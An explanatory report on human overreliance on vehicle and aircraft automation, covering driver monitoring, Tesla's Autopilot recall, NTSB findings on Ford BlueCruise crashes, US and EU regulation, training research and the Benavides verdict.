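Supporters of Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. Its crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice what Airbus's limits would normally allow. But the dive began after the captain mishandled an engine failure and let the aircraft roll over, and hard limits would probably have prevented that roll.

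Qantas 72, an Airbus flight, showed the danger of a computer that can refuse a pilot's command when its own data are wrong. MCAS departed from Boeing's philosophy because it kept counteracting pilots who didn't know it was there. Kahn and colleagues judge that both companies' approaches work when a manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to pilots. We can't use accident records to rank them, since modern airliners have very few fatal accidents and the two companies' aircraft differ in many other ways.

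The American military unintentionally ran a similar comparison. Its Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems work in much the same way, but the Army trained Patriot crews to trust the machine, while the Navy trained Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement. In 2003, Patriot misidentified two friendly aircraft, and three people died. In 1988, Aegis correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew of the USS Vincennes reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

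Cars with partial automation generally follow Boeing's approach, since a driver can overrule the system by steering or braking. This makes sense while the driver is expected to catch the system's mistakes. A passenger in a Waymo can ask the car to pull over but can't steer it.

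## What reduces overreliance?

Carmakers and airlines can try to make people supervise automation better, or they can limit the harm when people don't. Warnings and training change behaviour, but often only partly or briefly. In cars, automatic emergency braking (AEB) has the best evidence of preventing crashes, and it works without making drivers more attentive. For most other remedies, nobody has measured whether they prevent crashes.

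### How cars check that drivers are watching

The older method uses a sensor that measures torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. The sensor can detect the small forces applied by hands resting on the wheel, but these are weak evidence of where the driver is looking. The check can also be very easy to pass. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes. According to the NTSB, the car had detected force on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%.

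A camera provides more direct evidence. It films the driver's face, and software uses the head and eyes to estimate where the driver is looking. Ford's BlueCruise divides the possible gaze directions into zones, such as the windscreen, the central screen and the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen.

A BlueCruise driver who looks away for five seconds gets a visual warning and usually a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane markings. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, the driver also gets a warning after 15 seconds without applying any steering force.

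Drivers respond to these alerts but aren't necessarily ready to act. Tesla drivers in a month-long study by IIHS and MIT learned to silence warnings sooner. On the Gothenburg test track, reminders kept people's eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still hit the obstacle. So monitoring can probably reduce the time people spend looking at their phones, but it can't detect a driver who is watching the road and expects the car to brake.

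Feng describes the same difficulty with cars that talk to their drivers. A driver who glances up when asked may have understood the road ahead or may just be complying. In a test-track study that Feng cites, conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the analysis did not establish whether they took over from the car any better.

Drivers can also deliberately evade monitoring. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary in September whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards against such evasion. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas.

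Cars could monitor drivers more strictly. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, reserves its top ratings for cars that track the driver's eyes. Under its standard, a car should warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The BlueCruise driver in San Antonio looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would probably have exceeded the ten-second limit before he crashed. But he had already looked away again after two warnings, so another might not have changed his behaviour.

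### Tesla's 2023 recall

Tesla's recall of about two million cars is the largest attempt so far to reduce overreliance with a software update. It followed an NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, which NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

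Investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these frontal crashes. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for more than ten. The drivers had met Tesla's monitoring requirements before they crashed.

NHTSA concluded that, unlike other carmakers, Tesla combined weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use very widely. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to steer along with it and switching off its lane steering if they pushed harder, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. In 55 crashes, drivers seemed to have switched off the lane steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and 43 of these crashes happened less than five seconds later.

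Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023. According to Kahn and colleagues, the update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified the controls and added checks when a driver switched the system on. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to the system. The update came with no training, only a written summary that drivers could ignore.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the update by January 2026, so owners' failure to install it can't explain any disappointing results.

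NHTSA began to doubt the remedy within months. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened a new inquiry that April, lists 20 crashes of updated cars. It adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the camera couldn't see the driver, NHTSA's tests found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update. Philip Koopman, the researcher who criticised Tesla's crash statistics, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

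The 20 crashes don't show whether the recall worked. They occurred over four and a half months, a much slower pace than the 216 crashes of the same three types that NHTSA had counted in about a year before September 2023. But crash reports can arrive late, the agency may not have found every case, and nobody has published how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update. NHTSA's inquiry was still open in May 2026, two years after it began.

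### Limits built into the car

A carmaker can prevent some kinds of misuse without judging the driver's attention, by limiting where and how fast the system works. Ford's BlueCruise works hands-free only on certain mapped motorways and only up to 80 mph, so a driver can't use it hands-free on a country road. But in the cars involved in the two fatal crashes, the hands-on mode worked on most roads with lane markings, at up to 113 mph. Both crashes happened on roads where Ford allowed hands-free driving, so restricting the system to approved roads would not have prevented them.

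A lower speed cap on hands-free driving might have helped. Ford allowed it at up to 80 mph even though, above 65 mph, the cruise control ignored vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. The NTSB found that the collision warning and automatic brakes would have been more likely to help if the Ford in Philadelphia had been going at the 45 mph limit. A car at 72 mph also has to lose about 2.6 times as much energy to stop as one at 45 mph, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

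Ford also let drivers turn off AEB while using BlueCruise, although AEB came back on the next time the car started. Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that BlueCruise 1.4 and later versions work only with AEB on. This rule is sensible, but it would not have changed either crash, because AEB was on in both cars and never braked. According to CBT News, NTSB concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

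Another approach is to leave the driver with something to do. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the car. Drivers notice that such a car keeps to its lane less precisely, so they rely on it less. A car that steers slightly worse may therefore be safer with a driver, though shared steering can't help when the driver's hands are off the wheel.

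The car can also display how confident its automated system is. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested such a display with 59 drivers in a simulator. Drivers who saw it trusted the car less and took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time on other things, apparently because they could tell when it was safe to do so. This is close to calibrated trust, but it depends on the car detecting when its system is unreliable. In several of the low-visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving hadn't detected that its cameras were impaired, so a confidence display might have shown high confidence just before impact.

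### What the NTSB recommended after the BlueCruise crashes

NTSB investigates accidents but can't order anyone to change anything. Its March 2026 report on the two crashes made six new recommendations:

| To | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Publish guidelines for partial automation, including top speeds based on what each system can handle |
| NHTSA | Require cars to alert their maker to serious crashes, to record what the automation was doing, and to have monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road |
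| Ford | Improve its driver monitoring, keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is on, and reduce how far drivers can set the speed above the limit |

The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Such a system might have done more in Philadelphia than any change to BlueCruise, because it would also work when the automation was off.

Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". It pointed out that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and it called alcohol impairment a key factor in the crashes. The point about alcohol is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the impaired driver was in the stopped Honda.

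NHTSA can order recalls and write binding rules. It said that it would review the recommendations and that it had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to Reuters journalist Shepardson. NHTSA's record suggests that new rules may take a long time. NTSB first asked for standard recording of automation data in 2017, and NHTSA eventually planned to propose such a rule but dropped the plan in 2025.

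### American and European rules

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards covers partial automation as a whole. In Europe, an approval authority has to accept a system before a carmaker can sell it. The European Union also applies UN Regulation No. 171, which has been in force since September 2024 and which the United States does not apply. Its requirements for Level 2 systems include checking that the driver is engaged and escalating warnings if the driver is not.

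| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The carmaker certifies its own car | An authority must approve the system |
| Driver monitoring | No federal requirement | Distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026 |
| Crash recorders | Need not record whether partial automation was on | Must record the state of safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash |
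| Independent ratings | IIHS and Consumer Reports rate safeguards against misuse | Euro NCAP rates driver monitoring, and tests cruise control against stationary cars at up to 130 km/h |

Europe's distraction warnings also operate during manual driving, when distraction is dangerous too. The rules are stricter as written, but there is no good evidence yet that they have prevented crashes. Simply comparing European and American crash rates wouldn't show this, because roads, cars and driving habits also differ.

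### Showing people failures before they meet them

Drivers often learn what their car's automation can do by using it, and nobody tests them after a software update. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a highly capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Someone who rents an unfamiliar car could therefore trust its automation too much.

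Explaining the risk of errors has a modest effect. Skitka's students followed fewer false instructions after learning about automation bias, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. Experiencing failures may work better. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though they still didn't check everything they should have.

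The benefit can fade quickly. For *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people on a similar simulation. During training, the automation worked perfectly for some people, missed faults for others, and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. This produced differences in trust, but they disappeared during a three-hour test a week later. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were also very likely to follow it when it misdiagnosed one. So training probably has to cover each kind of failure and be repeated.

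Training probably would not have prevented the crashes that the NTSB has investigated. The board found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either BlueCruise crash or in the partial automation crashes it investigated earlier. Training can't do much for a driver who knows the car's limits and looks at a phone anyway.

### Practice at flying by hand

Regulators already require airline pilots to train for failures. Since March 2019, FAA rules have required U.S. airlines to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from full stalls, flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, and flying departures and arrivals by hand. The copilots of Air France 447 had never trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

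The FAA's guidance on everyday flying is weaker because it isn't binding. Its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines give pilots regular chances to fly by hand and train them to monitor the aircraft's path and choose a suitable level of automation. Airlines can still decide how much practice their pilots get.

Flying by hand mainly prepares pilots to take over from the autopilot. Ebbatson's simulator study found that pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely, which suggests that the benefit fades unless they keep practising. But practice may not make pilots check the instruments more often when the autopilot is on, and the Eastern 401 crew's problem was that they didn't check them often enough. Fatal accidents are now so rare that it would take many years to see whether the 2022 guidance has prevented any.

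### Names and advertising

NHTSA's investigators thought the name "Autopilot" suggested that drivers were not in control and could lead them to trust the system too much. They noted that other carmakers generally used words such as "assist". Regulators have made the same complaint about "Full Self-Driving", and Tesla has since added "(Supervised)" to that name, according to Newsday.

California's motor vehicle department went further, accusing Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with both names. In December 2025 an administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and by February 2026 the company had avoided a sales halt, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

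Experiments show that a system's name and description change what people believe about it, but nobody has shown that renaming a system changes how existing owners drive. Their months of experience with the car probably influence them more than the name does.

### The Benavides verdict

A court can make a carmaker pay damages for a design that encourages overreliance, even when the driver was mostly to blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

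In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending that August.

Tesla has influential supporters. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct wasn't reprehensible enough to justify punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

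The Chamber's objection would be stronger if Tesla's design had been typical. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for its weak monitoring, although it did so years after the crash. Large verdicts probably do give carmakers a reason to improve monitoring, and carmakers, unlike drivers, can change the design of every car. But litigation is slow. The jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and the award may not survive the appeal.

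### Should a human supervise at all?

The NTSB writes that decades of research have shown that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. If so, it might be better to stop asking them to do it, though whether that would be safer depends on how well the automation works.

Suppose a machine makes one dangerous error every *m* miles. Its supervisor catches a share *c* of these errors but also causes one every *w* miles by intervening wrongly. The supervisor prevents *c*/*m* errors per mile and adds 1/*w*, so supervision reduces errors only if *w* is greater than *m*/*c*. If the machine errs every 5,000 miles and the supervisor catches half of its errors, supervision helps as long as wrong interventions are rarer than one in 10,000 miles. If the machine errs every 5 million miles, wrong interventions must be rarer than one in 10 million miles.

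A poor machine therefore needs a supervisor, even an inattentive one, but a very good machine works better alone. The difficult cases are cars that drive well enough for drivers to stop watching but not well enough to drive alone. Waymo avoids this problem by restricting its driverless cars to places where they drive well. Ford and General Motors plan to sell cars by 2028 that let drivers look away from the road. Drivers would no longer have to monitor these cars constantly, but if the cars are Level 3, as Ford's is, drivers will still have to take over on request. BMW and Mercedes have just abandoned systems of this kind.

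The case for keeping a human operator is stronger in airliners than in cars. Pilots often deal with malfunctions and changes of plan, they usually have more time to respond than drivers do, and there is no safety record for airliners without pilots.

In an ordinary car, the roles can also be reversed, with the human driving and the machine monitoring for mistakes. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works this way, and the evidence for it is much stronger than for partial automation.

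False alarms limit how far carmakers can take this, because people switch off systems that annoy them. Suppose one version of AEB prevents 50% of rear-end crashes and everyone leaves it on. A more sensitive version prevents 60% but brakes for no reason so often that a quarter of owners turn it off. If those owners are otherwise typical, the more sensitive version will prevent only 45% of rear-end crashes across all the cars that have it. Switching AEB back on whenever the car starts, as Ford does, reduces this loss but annoys some drivers every day.

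Nuisance alerts matter less for partial automation than for emergency braking. If strict monitoring irritates drivers into turning off the lane steering, they lose some convenience, but there is no good evidence that they lose any safety. Regulators can therefore be much stricter about monitoring in Level 2 cars than about making emergency brakes more sensitive, provided that drivers can turn off the lane steering without turning off emergency braking.
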